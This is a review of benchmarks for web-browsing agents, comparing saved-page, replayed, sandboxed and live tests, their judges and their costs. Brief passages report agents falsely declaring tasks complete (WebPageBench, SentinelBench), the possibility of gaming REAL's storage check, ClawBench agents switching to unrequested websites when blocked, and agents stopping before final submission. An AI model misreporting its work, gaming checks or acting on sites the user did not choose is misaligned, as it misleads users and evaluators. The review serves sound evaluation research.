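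Suppose an agent scores 40% and, as in the audit, 10.7% of its recorded failures were really successes. If all its recorded successes were correct, its true rate would be about 46%. But Dong and colleagues did not audit recorded successes, so they cannot say how many were wrong. If 16% were, as the rules' precision in AgentRewardBench suggests, the true rate would be back at about 40%. In AgentRewardBench, missed successes outnumbered wrong passes, and the rules underestimated every agent on the three benchmarks that Lù and colleagues compared in detail.

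### The strongest judges of 2026

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it can't adapt them to what the agent did. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant screenshots for each. A separate pass looks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an added warranty. Finally, it judges whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

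Outside annotators labelled 106 runs of Fara-7B, Microsoft's small browser model, on Online-Mind2Web. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for two hypothetical agents.

| Judge | Agreement | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Reported score if the true rate is 16% | Reported score if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 48% | 88% | 60% | 64% | 85% |
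| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 64% | 88% | 40% | 48% | 83% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 88% | 69% | 8% | 18% | 63% |

The Universal Verifier is by far the best of the three for a weak agent, but it is the worst for a strong one because it rejects nearly a third of real successes. It agreed with people 88% of the time, but a judge that failed every run would have agreed about 84% of the time, since the error rates imply that only about one run in six succeeded. Its kappa was 0.58. On another 140 Fara-7B runs from a different benchmark, it agreed with Microsoft's own annotators 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64.

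WebJudge scored 64% here, against 85.7% in its creators' test. The two tests used different agents and annotators. The annotators here also saw the Universal Verifier's criteria, though not its scores, while they worked, which may have brought their verdicts closer to the verifier's. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Some of these changes probably corrected failures they had missed, but others may show only that the explanation was persuasive.

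Error rates from one agent don't carry over well to another. Rosset and colleagues also rescored GPT-5's runs, and its success rate fell from 90.6% to 71.0% on WebVoyager and from 62.0% to 48.6% on Online-Mind2Web. Solving the formula for p gives

p = (R − b) / (a − b)

If the formula is applied with the error rates measured on Fara-7B, GPT-5's true success rate would be 67% on Online-Mind2Web and 103% on WebVoyager. A rate above 100% is impossible, so the verifier's error rates must be different on GPT-5's WebVoyager runs. To correct an agent's score on a benchmark with the formula, a developer needs people to label a sample of that agent's runs on that benchmark.

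Other recent judges have higher agreement rates. The judge that Xu and colleagues built for CAP matched people on 96% of 50 tasks (kappa 0.84). In *CUA-Universe* (2026), agreement reached 97.0% (kappa 0.94), but the runs used software applications instead of live websites. The judge in *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents, matched people on 88% to 97% of 100 cases, depending on what it was judging.

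At the lower end, *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports agreement on 43 of 50 final verdicts, or 86%. Samples of 50 are too small to show that this differs from Xu and colleagues' 96%, since the true rate could plausibly be as high as 93% in the first study and as low as 87% in the second.

A judge that makes errors can still measure an improvement accurately. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) tested an agent on WebVoyager tasks with and without a memory of earlier runs. Three people relabelled 100 runs without knowing which version had produced each one, and they agreed with the AI judge on 92% to 94%. The measured benefit of memory was 15.52 points using the judge's labels and 15.53 using the people's. With so few runs, a match this close is partly luck, but the formula predicts a close match when a judge makes few errors and makes them equally often for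 both versions.

### How far people agree

All of these comparisons use human verdicts as the standard, but people often disagree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of graduate students agreed on 88.4% of phone-agent runs. In the Microsoft study, the kappa between annotators was only 0.53 to 0.57.

Many of these disagreements are about what the task requires more than what the agent did. Rosset and colleagues ask whether an agent may book a table through OpenTable when the user mentioned Resy, and whether "Where is NeurIPS 2025?" requires both of the conference's locations. They decided that most users would accept the other booking site. Under that policy, they rejected 8 of 30 AgentRewardBench runs that its experts had labelled successful. Both sets of labels come from specialists, so a judge could match one set closely and still score poorly against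 the other.

Akkil and colleagues recommend human judges until researchers have validated automatic ones more thoroughly, because the best agents may be only a few points apart. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but an AI judge with known error rates is more practical during development, when someone has to score thousands of runs.

### Matching the recording is also a judge

The formula also applies to static tests, where requiring an agent to match every recorded step is a strict way to judge whether it can complete a task. If the site hasn't changed and the agent stops when it is done, this test accepts almost no failures, so b is close to 0 and the reported score is roughly a × p.

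Zheng and colleagues' experiment with 90 tasks gives a rough estimate of a, the share of an agent's live successes that the static test recognises. The ordinary SeeAct matched every step in 3 tasks and completed 34 live, so the static test recognised at most about 9% of its successes. The fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL matched every step in 4 tasks and completed 8 live, so its share was at most 50%. These shares are only approximate because the saved-page predictions and the live runs were separate attempts, but the gap between them shows why the static test wrongly ranked Flan-T5 XL above SeeAct.

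The rules in AgentRewardBench accepted 55.9% of successful runs. Most AI judges accept more, but they also pass more failed runs. Replacing a step-matching test with even a mediocre live judge can therefore reduce total error for an agent whose steps often differ from the reference.

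## What each kind of test costs and which tasks it can include

Running an agent once on Online-Mind2Web's 300 live tasks has cost between $5 and $1,610 in model fees, depending on the agent and its model. Having people judge the 300 runs costs another $3,500. A static test needs neither browsers nor judges. It can also include tasks that end with pressing a "Buy" button, since this is safe on a saved page. Most live tests leave such tasks out.

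### Paying for the model

On saved pages, the simplest agent calls its model once per step. The three test splits of Multimodal-Mind2Web have 1,013 tasks and about 6,400 steps, so a full test takes about 6,400 calls. Agents that choose page elements from a list need more calls. In the set-ups that Zheng and colleagues describe, SeeAct makes about four calls per step because it writes out its action and then considers 50 elements in groups of 17. MindAct considers the elements in groups of five, so it makes at least ten calls per step.

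The screenshots for all 6,400 steps come to about 28 million tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices from $0.10 per million input tokens for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At those prices, reading every screenshot once would have cost between about $2.80 and $420.

Kapoor and colleagues' project, known as HAL, includes Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, which reports what each agent spent on the 300 live tasks. Two of the models show how much the agent matters:

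| Model | Agent | Tasks completed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SeeAct | 42.3% | $171 |
| GPT-5 | Browser Use | 32.0% | $736 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Browser Use | 29.0% | $9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SeeAct | 26.7% | $5 |

With GPT-5, Browser Use cost more than four times as much as SeeAct and completed fewer tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two agents cost $246, and the other cost $1,577 but completed only ten more tasks.

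Some of these figures are too high. In October 2026, HAL's maintainers reported that their software had counted some model responses twice, which exactly doubled the cost in the affected rows. They have not yet recalculated the costs, which also ignore provider discounts for repeated input. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would remain even if the higher figure were halved. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median of $276 per run of the benchmark, calculated before the maintainers announced the error, so the true median is probably between $138 and $276.

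Newer models are not necessarily cheaper to test. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) reports the model cost per task on the company's set of 180 live tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.92 per task, GPT-6 Astra $10.77, and the company's own fast model $0.11. At those rates, one pass through 300 similar tasks would cost $576 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $3,231 with GPT-6 Astra.

Live runs cost more mainly because the agent uses far more tokens. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live sites, such as ordering food or applying for a job. The models averaged between 1.2 and 5.8 million tokens per task, costing $0.11 to $7.51. By comparison, the screenshots for an average Mind2Web task come to about 27,000 tokens. ClawBench tasks are longer, and an agent often resends its earlier steps to the model with each new call.

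Failed runs add to the cost of live tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 tool calls (clicks, page readings and so on) when it succeeded and 120 when it failed. Static tests avoid the cost of these extra steps because the number of steps is fixed in advance.

Most of the cost comes from letting the agent act, whether or not the site is live. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports model costs of $166 to about $800 for 300 tasks in a sandbox, excluding the cost of hosting the sites.

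Costs like these limit how often researchers repeat a test and how long they let an agent work. HAL's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, and Ndzomga notes that this paid for only one run of each combination of agent and model. *An Illusion of Progress?* limited the number of steps and turned off Claude 3.7's extended reasoning to save money.

### Waiting for the runs

Operator took up to 44 minutes on some Online-Mind2Web tasks, and between 29 and 1,370 seconds (about 23 minutes) when Akkil and colleagues tested it on their revised WebVoyager tasks. In ClawBench, people took a median of 266 seconds per task, while the models' medians ranged from 196 to 1,734 seconds. The fastest model, GPT-5.4, was quick mostly because it gave up early. The slowest, GLM-5, reached the 30-minute limit in nearly half of its runs.

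GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 14.3 minutes per task in Browser Use's tests. At that speed, 300 tasks would take three days if run one after another, or about an hour and a half in 50 browsers at once. Kapoor and colleagues cut their evaluations from weeks to hours by spreading them over hundreds of virtual machines. On live websites, though, a burst of visits from one tester may trigger a site's defences against automation.

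A static test can also run every step at the same time. The agent can answer step 4 of the truck task before step 3, because the recording already contains the page and the history for both. On a live site, the agent can't start step 4 until it has finished step 3.

### Judging and upkeep

Scoring a static test costs almost nothing because a program compares each answer with the recorded action. Live runs need a judge, and human judges are expensive. Careerflow charges $3,500 to review the first 300 runs and $10 for each run after that. Developers need this review to appear on the official Online-Mind2Web leaderboard. Part of the fee goes to the Ohio State research group that helped create the benchmark.

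The group's own evaluation of six agents covered 1,800 runs. With at least two people judging each run, it required at least 3,600 verdicts.

AI judges are much cheaper, but their cost can grow with the length of the run. WebJudge makes one call to list the key points, one for each screenshot and one for the verdict, so a run with 10 screenshots takes 12 calls and a run with 100 takes 102. WebJudge-7B, a smaller model trained to examine the screenshots instead, leaves only two calls to the larger model for a run of any length. In WebArena-Pro, judging 300 runs of the stronger agents with a small open model cost less than $4.

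People have to build the tasks for both kinds of test. For a static test, someone has to record every step, and for a live test, someone has to decide what counts as success. WebCanvas's 542 tasks needed 2,439 key nodes (Pan et al.). Live tests also need repairs afterwards, while static tests don't because their pages are saved. At WebCanvas's repair rate of about 13% a year, a live benchmark of 300 tasks would need about 40 repaired each year.

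### A budget for 300 tasks

Suppose a developer wants to test one agent on 300 tasks three times, or 900 runs in all. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- Each live run costs $1.92 in model fees and takes 14.3 minutes, as Browser Use reported for GPT-6.1 Sol.
- A hosted browser costs $0.02 an hour, the price Browser Use charges, leaving out network traffic.
- People judge at Careerflow's prices, and an AI judge costs $4 per 300 runs.
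- A static task has 6.4 steps, and each step takes one call with 5,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The price is that of Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, which makes the static estimate a high one.

| | Static test | Live test, AI judge | Live test, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $648 | $1,728 | $1,728 |
| Browsers | $0 | $4 | $4 |
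| Judging | $0 | $12 | $9,500 |
| Total | $648 | $1,744 | $11,232 |

Human judging costs more than everything else combined. A developer could pay people to judge only the first pass and use the AI judge for the other two, which brings the total to about $5,240. The developer could also use the human verdicts to measure how often the AI judge errs on this agent. The $12 for AI judging is probably too low for live sites, where graders can't settle some questions by checking a database, as WebArena-Pro's graders can.

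The gap in model fees between static and live tests depends on the model. At Gemini 2.0 Flash's prices, the same static test would cost about $4. SeeAct's reported live cost with that model is $15 for three passes, or half that if HAL counted the model's responses twice. Human judges would cost at least 600 times as much as an agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents completed, because tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to show which agent is better. Across the benchmarks in the study, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents, but it predicted their scores much less accurately. The method needs full results from earlier agents of similar ability. HAL's agents completed 18% to 42% of Online-Mind2Web, so tasks of medium difficulty for them would no longer distinguish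 between systems that complete 97% of the benchmark.

### What live tests leave out

A user might want an agent to reserve the truck as well as find it. Most live benchmarks leave out the reservation, because it would make a real truck unavailable to other customers and might charge a real card.

Besides excluding logins, Zheng and colleagues had a person check each action before the agent carried it out, to comply with websites' user agreements. With four agents and 90 tasks, that meant supervising 360 runs. Supervision would be impractical for the 900 runs in the budget above, and the results don't show how the agent would behave unsupervised.

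Other researchers avoid the problem through the tasks they choose. Akkil and colleagues, for example, changed "book" a hotel to "find" a hotel. These choices are reasonable, but together they skew live benchmarks towards looking things up. Scores near 100% on lookup tasks are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to make a purchase.

Static data can include the final step of a task, because the people recording Mind2Web could log a click without performing it. The recordings can therefore test whether an agent would press the final button, but not whether the site would have accepted the form. Zhang and colleagues class Mind2Web as "read-only", which is true only in the sense that an agent's answers cannot change a website.

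### Blocking the final request

ClawBench takes on these tasks directly. Its 153 tasks on 144 live sites include purchases, reservations and job applications, and it prevents the consequences by stopping one message from the browser to the website:

1. A person carries out the task and identifies the request that would make it final, such as the one a browser sends when a customer clicks "Place order".
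2. During the agent's run, software in the browser watches all outgoing traffic and lets everything else through.
3. When the agent triggers the final request, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the company.
4. An AI judge compares the agent's run and the saved contents with the person's.

In the truck task, the agent could fill in the customer's name and click "Reserve", and the judge could then check the truck, the zip code and the time in the blocked request.

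The software blocked the final request in all 153 human runs without stopping ordinary browsing. Among 177,687 other requests that sent data during the agents' runs, 464 contained words such as "submit" or "payment", and the researchers found none that had an irreversible effect. But the agents triggered the block in only 111 of 1,224 runs, so their runs tested the block much less than those totals suggest.

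The protection also covers only the request the person identified. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that switched to another website when the first blocked them, in one case replacing a rental application on Zillow with a contact message on another site. A filter for Zillow's request would not catch that message.

ClawBench excludes tasks that require payments it cannot safely intercept, paid subscriptions, mandatory phone codes or identity checks, as well as tasks with several irreversible steps. It includes sites that resist automation, which affects its scores. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of tasks. In a sample of 26 of its failures, eight involved bot defences and five involved getting stuck at a login or sign-up page.

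In another seven of those failures, the agent did most of the work but stopped before submitting, a weakness that tests without a final step cannot detect. Six of the eight models often reached the last confirmation and did not complete it. Some of this may be caution that developers trained into the models, but the order the user asked for would still not be placed.

### Where saved pages are more practical

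Static tests are well suited to choosing between versions of the same agent because they cost little and their pages don't change. Zheng and colleagues used them to compare three methods of turning GPT-4V's descriptions into clicks on the same saved pages. On 30 cross-task tasks, the methods reached step success rates of 16.1%, 20.3% and 39.1%, and the researchers tested only the best one on live sites. Testing all three live would have added 180 supervised runs.

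A static score was also a fair way to compare the three versions, because they all used the same model to plan and so probably had similar tendencies.

A static test also shows where an agent went wrong. Because each step has a known answer, Zheng and colleagues could collect 100 cases in which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong element from a labelled screenshot. In 54 cases the model invented a label for an element that had none, and in the other 46 it attached the wrong label to the right element. The ClawBench researchers had to read the logs of individual runs to diagnose failures.

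Anyone can repeat a static test on identical input. If a new version of a deterministic agent gives different answers at 40 of 6,400 steps, the new version caused the differences, and the developer can inspect all 40. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can repeat a ClawBench run exactly, so they keep videos, network traffic and screenshots to let others check the verdicts.

The recordings are also useful for training. Multimodal-Mind2Web's training split contains 1,009 tasks on 73 websites, with an average of 7.7 actions each. That gives nearly 7,800 examples of a real page paired with a sensible next action. Live runs also provide pages, but someone still has to decide which of the agent's actions are worth copying.

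## Sandboxes, recorded sites and other designs in between

Testers can also let every agent act freely from the same starting point. Some host working copies of websites, some replay recordings of real sites, and some have AI models write new sites. None of these approaches reproduces everything a live site offers.

### WebArena and its corrections

WebArena is the best-known sandbox. To keep its sites realistic, *WebArena* (2023) uses open-source software that many working websites also run on, and data imported from real sites. In one task, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on a copy of Wikipedia, looks up their locations to plan a route, and writes the route into a file in a code repository. A program checks the file's contents, so any method that produces the right contents passes.

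The benchmark has 812 tasks. *WebForge* cites early results of 14.4% for GPT-4 and 78.2% for people.

For many questions, the original checks compare text. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, counts 176 tasks in which the answer only has to contain a required string and 45 in which it must match exactly. The "contains" check can pass an agent that lists ten products when only one is right, while the exact-match check can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, as happened with Acadia National Park.

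Some reference answers were also wrong. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 tasks, including one whose reference answer was 24 orders when the right number was 21, so an agent that counted correctly would have failed. Other corrections only fixed spelling, so probably far fewer than 71 tasks were impossible to pass.

The business software company ServiceNow has since released WebArena Verified, which keeps the original sites but repairs the tasks and the checks. ServiceNow audited all 812 tasks. The table draws on the release's documentation, *WebArena-Verified*.

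| Problem | Original WebArena | WebArena Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of answers | Compares text, or asks an AI model | The agent fills in set fields, and a program converts dates, currencies and so on to one format |
| An agent opens the right page but never reports the data | Can pass | Fails, because the agent must return the data and state what kind of work it did |
| Tasks that cannot be done | One "N/A" answer | Separate codes, such as "not found" or "permission denied" |
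| Changes to a page's layout | Can break a check that looks for a page element | The program checks the requests that the browser sent to the site |

The last change also lets anyone rescore an old run, because the program needs only the agent's saved answer and network log. On live sites, by contrast, a judge who checks the cited pages a month later may reach a different verdict.

*WebArena Verified* reports in its abstract that its new checks reduced wrongly rejected successes by about 11% for the one agent evaluated. The abstract also describes a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks that cuts the cost of a test by 83%, but the documentation lists 258 tasks for that subset. A score on the Hard subset is therefore ambiguous unless the developer states which version was used.

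The network check also has a weakness, because it requires one particular request from the browser. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can create the forum post a task asks for without sending that request. The researchers therefore graded Baya with other checks. This problem is milder than the one with saved pages, because the check fixes only one request, while saved pages fix the whole route.

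Hosting the sites is also difficult because they are so large. The copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 gigabytes and the original GitLab site more than 100. *Web$hell* (2026) ran only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data could not be downloaded. In February 2026, ServiceNow released versions of the sites that are up to 92% smaller.

A sandbox can also exclude the agents that people most want to test. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of 532 tedious tasks on WebArena's sites, could not include OpenAI's Operator because attempts to connect it securely to the sandbox failed.

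WebArena covers only a few sites, but WebArena-Pro extends the approach to 20 applications and adds audio and video. Kerboua and colleagues report that the best agent they tested, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the benchmark's 300 tasks within 50 steps.

### Replicas of commercial sites

*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, imitates specific companies' websites instead of using open-source shops and forums. Its 11 replicas include "Omnizon" for Amazon, "Staynb" for Airbnb and "UDriver" for Uber. In one task, the agent must rebook the place in London where the user last stayed and message the landlord about it. Live benchmarks usually leave out such tasks.

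The replicas are the same for every run, with fixed prices, availability, messages and date. The agent is already logged in, and there are no CAPTCHAs. Testers can add faults through settings in the URL, such as a slow connection or a ride service that fails to find a driver.

Each replica records the user's actions in the browser's local storage, where a website can keep small amounts of data on a visitor's computer. When the agent finishes, a program compares the storage with its state at the start and checks that the required changes match exactly. For tasks that ask for information, an AI judge compares the agent's answer with a written rubric. Some tasks use both checks.

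In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 41.1% of the 112 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.4% and GPT-4o 14.3%. A later list, Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, gives 74.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it covers 233 tasks, so some of the rise may come from the change in tasks.

Programmed checks are not always better than AI judges. When Kara and colleagues tested agents on REAL, they used its AI judge throughout because they considered it more accurate than the check on local storage. The storage check may also be open to cheating, because REAL lets agents run their own code on a page, and an agent could in principle write the expected values into storage without using the site.

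A more basic limit is that the replicas include only the parts of Amazon or Airbnb that someone chose to copy, so an agent's failures on the missing features go undetected.

### Recorded sites and why replay fails

A recording of a real site requires no such design choices. A web archive file stores the code, images and other data that a site sent during a recording, and a replay server sends them again when a browser requests them. The network logs that Deng and colleagues saved with Mind2Web might allow the same kind of replay.

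A replay server works like a lookup table. When the browser requests an address, the server returns whatever response the recording holds for it. A live site computes a response to any request, including ones nobody has made before.

In the truck task, suppose the demonstrator searched for trucks in zip code 08817 at 02:30 PM. The archive holds the list of trucks for that search. If the agent mistypes the zip code, the browser requests a list that isn't in the archive, and the server can only return an error. The recording contains just one of the 600 searches a customer could make for a single zip code on a site with 30 pick-up dates and 20 pick-up times.

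The error in the replay also changes the test, because the agent can see that something is wrong. On the live site, it would see trucks in the wrong town and might not notice. An agent that takes a valid but unrecorded route in the replay sees the same error and may give up.

Replay can fail even when the agent does exactly what the demonstrator did. Some sites put the time, a random number or a session code in their addresses, so the same click produces a different request. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) compared the JavaScript functions called by replayed pages with those called by the originals, and found an average difference of 13% with common archive formats. The paper's own format reduces this to 0.7% by storing what each page did during the recording. This helps researchers who study how pages behave, but a recording contains no response to a new search.

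Replay does work for anything the page's own code handles without contacting the server, such as opening a menu, moving a slider or choosing a date from a calendar. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests such actions with 438 short tasks that a person can finish in 1 to 20 actions, such as setting a start date or typing "MacBook Pro" into cell A1 of a spreadsheet. The agent may take any route, and a small program checks the result, for example that a slider ends at 4.

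The researchers recorded 29 real sites, leaving out those that can't be archived, often because they block robots. They also had a language model write 62 artificial sites. The final test set of 200 tasks uses only the real sites, while the development set of 238 tasks uses both kinds. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | Development, artificial sites | Development, real sites | Final test, real sites |
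|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83.0 | 78.9 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5 | 72.7 | 61.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.9 | 11.7 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.9 | 14.5 | 9.2 |

The results of Srivastava and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that benchmarks need real sites because agents do worse on them. Claude Sonnet 4.0's scores on artificial and real sites in the development set differ by less than 3 points, but its scores on the two sets of real tasks differ by 17, so the choice of tasks mattered more than whether the site was real.

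### Sites written by AI models

WebForge uses AI models to build the whole test, including the websites. *WebForge* claims that this resolves the conflict between realism, reproducibility and scale. Four AI agents work in sequence:

1. The first plans a task and the site it needs, at a chosen level of difficulty.
2. The second builds the site, using text, images and prices from real websites.
3. The third repairs faults and adds nuisances such as pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and delays.
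4. The fourth follows the planned solution in a browser and rejects the task if it doesn't lead to the expected answer.

In one task, the user wants to book a wedding venue in May 2026, on a cheap date when the white roses are in full bloom, preferably a Saturday. The prices are in a colour-coded calendar and the flowering times are in a chart, both images. Only May 16 fits. The venue costs $3,200 that day and catering for 80 guests costs $7,200, so the total with a 10% fee is $11,440. The agent must report this total and the confirmation code.

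The confirmation code makes the task easy to score, because a model only has to compare the reported answer with the right one. In tasks of this kind, the site computes the code from what the agent has done, and a wrong booking can produce a false code that looks genuine. An agent that falsely claims success has no way to guess the right code.

The fourth agent passed 934 of 1,260 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro completed 75.9% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.9%, GPT-5.2 59.5% and the weakest model 12.7%. For 107 tasks, none of the 14 model set-ups succeeded.

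WebForge achieves scale, and it is reproducible because each site is a set of files that opens in a browser without a server. Its realism is more limited. *WebForge* acknowledges that its shops have tens or hundreds of products instead of millions, and that its sites cannot show live prices or let several users edit the same thing at once.

The way the tasks are made may also favour certain models. In the published wedding example, Gemini 3 Pro drafted the plan and Claude Opus 4.5 refined it, and models from the same two families lead the results, though they may simply be better at browsing. The last stage, in which an AI agent discarded 26% of the tasks, could introduce another bias. If the agent discarded some tasks because they were hard rather than broken, the remaining tasks lean towards what current models can do.

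### Sites that change on schedule

A sandbox can also reproduce some of the website changes that make live tests hard to repeat. TimeWarp has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop with about 1.18 million products, each in six versions, most of them modelled on web design from different periods. Some older versions have the search box at the bottom of the page or long articles without a table of contents, while a modern one has icons and pop-up advertisements.

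The researchers wrote 231 goals and paired each with all six versions, which gives 1,386 tasks. The articles, products and correct answers stay the same, so apart from random variation, any difference in an agent's score between versions comes from the design. Agents that work from screenshots were vulnerable to design changes, and so were text-based agents trained on a single version. Training on runs from several versions, with a method that also teaches the agent to plan and take notes, raised the success rate of one small model, Qwen-3 4B, from 20.4% to 37.7%.

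Programs check the results, and *TimeWarp* reports that they agreed with an AI judge on 99.87% of a set of runs. The runs came from a strong agent working from a plan, and nearly all succeeded, so the figure shows that the programs rarely reject good runs but gives little evidence of how often they accept bad ones.

TimeWarp shows how agents cope with designs that people have already seen. It cannot show how they will cope with the next redesign.

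*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) changes the content of its sites during the test. In its 100 tasks, an agent must watch a site and respond to an event, such as applying for a job when a new post mentions Kubernetes. Ten imitation applications replay the same scripted emails, messages and price changes for every agent. In 20 tasks, the event never happens, which catches agents that claim to have seen it. Completion rates ranged from 46% to 75%.

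### Sites that record what the agent did

Because testers control a sandbox's code, they can also make the site log every meaningful action. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) does this for six Russian-language sites, including a bookshop, a railway ticket office and a hotel search. When a user adds an item to the basket, for example, the site records an event with the item's number and the quantity.

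Each of the 152 tasks lists the events it requires, 3.4 on average, and the agent succeeds only if all of them appear in the log. In one railway task, an agent that picks the wrong fare meets six of the seven conditions and fails. The order of events doesn't matter. For quantities, the last event counts, so an agent that adds two copies of a book and then a third fails a task that asked for two. The conditions cover only what must happen, so an agent that also adds an unwanted item might still pass.

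The benchmark separately records whether the agent declared a task finished. One combination of agent and model declared every task finished but met the conditions in only 59%, so a judge that relied on its reports would have scored it at 100%. Scoring from the log avoids this problem because the log contains only what the site registered.

WebPageBench can also change only one control on a page. One version of a task might have a pop-up calendar and another a text box for the date, with the same instruction and required events. Comparing the two would show how much an agent's success depends on the type of control, though a developer would still have to examine both runs to tell whether the agent misunderstood the task or could not use the calendar. Emelyanov and colleagues built 87 such variants but have not published separate results for them.

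WebStep goes further and tracks the whole state of the site behind the page. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, first define each of their ten sites as a function:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

Here aₜ is a meaningful action, such as a search, a filter or a purchase, which may take several clicks. The state sₜ consists of where the agent is (the page, the filters and any open windows) and which details it has been shown so far. The site generates each page from this state, so the log records exactly what the agent did and saw.

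A program generates the 1,800 tasks along with the items on the site, so that exactly one item meets the user's requirements. It often adds decoys that look identical in the search results and differ only on their own pages. For example, two trucks might differ only in their mileage charge.

The log can be used to split success into two parts. Exploration is the percentage of tasks in which the last item the agent opened before its final action was the right one. Execution is the percentage of those tasks that the agent then completed. The table gives both.

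| Agent | Tasks completed | Exploration | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.7 |
| OpenAI computer use | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2 | 66.3 | 86.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 |
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 |

The last three agents complete similar shares of tasks for different reasons. UI-TARS finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl but is less likely to finish the task after finding it, so a developer would train the two differently.

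Chung and colleagues can also locate the decisive mistake without a recorded path. They compare a successful run and a failed run on the same task and find the last state that both reached. After that state, the failing agent's first wrong move was usually to open the wrong item's page. Like a static test, the method diagnoses failures step by step, but it works with any route. It needs at least one successful run for comparison, so it can't explain failures on tasks that no agent completes.

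One of their measures does use a reference path. To find out which skills an agent lacks, they check whether it used each type of action that appears in one of the shortest solutions. An agent that filters a list where that solution uses a search would appear to lack the search skill, even if it finished the task.

### Do sandbox scores predict live ones?

*WebChoreArena* tested the same three models in its sandbox and on 70 similar tasks written for live websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed and, for the live tasks, the number as well.

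| Model | Sandbox | Live sites | Live tasks completed, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | 4 |

The models rank in the same order in the sandbox and on live sites. The sandbox correctly placed GPT-4o below the two stronger models, but those two differed by only five tasks on live sites (22 against 17), which could be chance. Both lost about a third of their sandbox score on live sites. The live tasks were different and may have been harder, and the researchers also report that many sites blocked the agents. This suggests that sandbox scores are useful for ranking agents that are far apart, but not for estimating how often they will succeed on the web.

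*WebForge* offers weaker evidence, reporting that a separate benchmark of 100 hard tasks from Browser Use ranks the top models in the same order. However, the two published rankings share only Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, since one includes GPT-5 and the other GPT-5.2. Two benchmarks would agree on the order of two models half the time by chance.

Rankings can even change within one sandbox. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, compared versions of the software that controls an agent on WebArena Verified, under clean conditions and under moderate stress. The order reversed in all 12 comparisons they could make. These are not independent, because they repeat the same comparison with different random seeds, budgets and model-serving software. Even so, a developer who tested only under clean conditions would have chosen the version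 that did worse under stress.

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that controlled and live tests provide complementary evidence and that neither can replace the other. According to the paper, a fair comparison needs the same conditions for every agent, which repeated side-by-side live runs can also provide.

### The four kinds of test compared

| | Saved pages | Recorded sites | Sandboxes | Live sites |
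|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to explore | None, because the next page always comes from the recording | Only what the page's code or the recording can supply | Complete within the hosted sites | Complete, unless a site blocks the agent |
| Range of sites | Wide: 137 in Mind2Web, 155 in WebLINX | 29 real sites in WARC-Bench | Usually 3 to 20, though WebForge generates hundreds | 15 in WebVoyager, 136 in Online-Mind2Web |
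| Repeatability | Identical input every time | Identical, if the replay handles changing addresses | Same starting point after each reset | Low, because sites, answers and access change |
| Judging | Match with the recorded action | Program checks the final page or answer | Program checks the site's data, log or answer, sometimes with an AI judge | People or an AI judge |
| Cost | Lowest: as little as one model call per step | Short runs, with little hosting | Full runs, plus building and hosting the sites | Full runs, plus judging and repairs to tasks |
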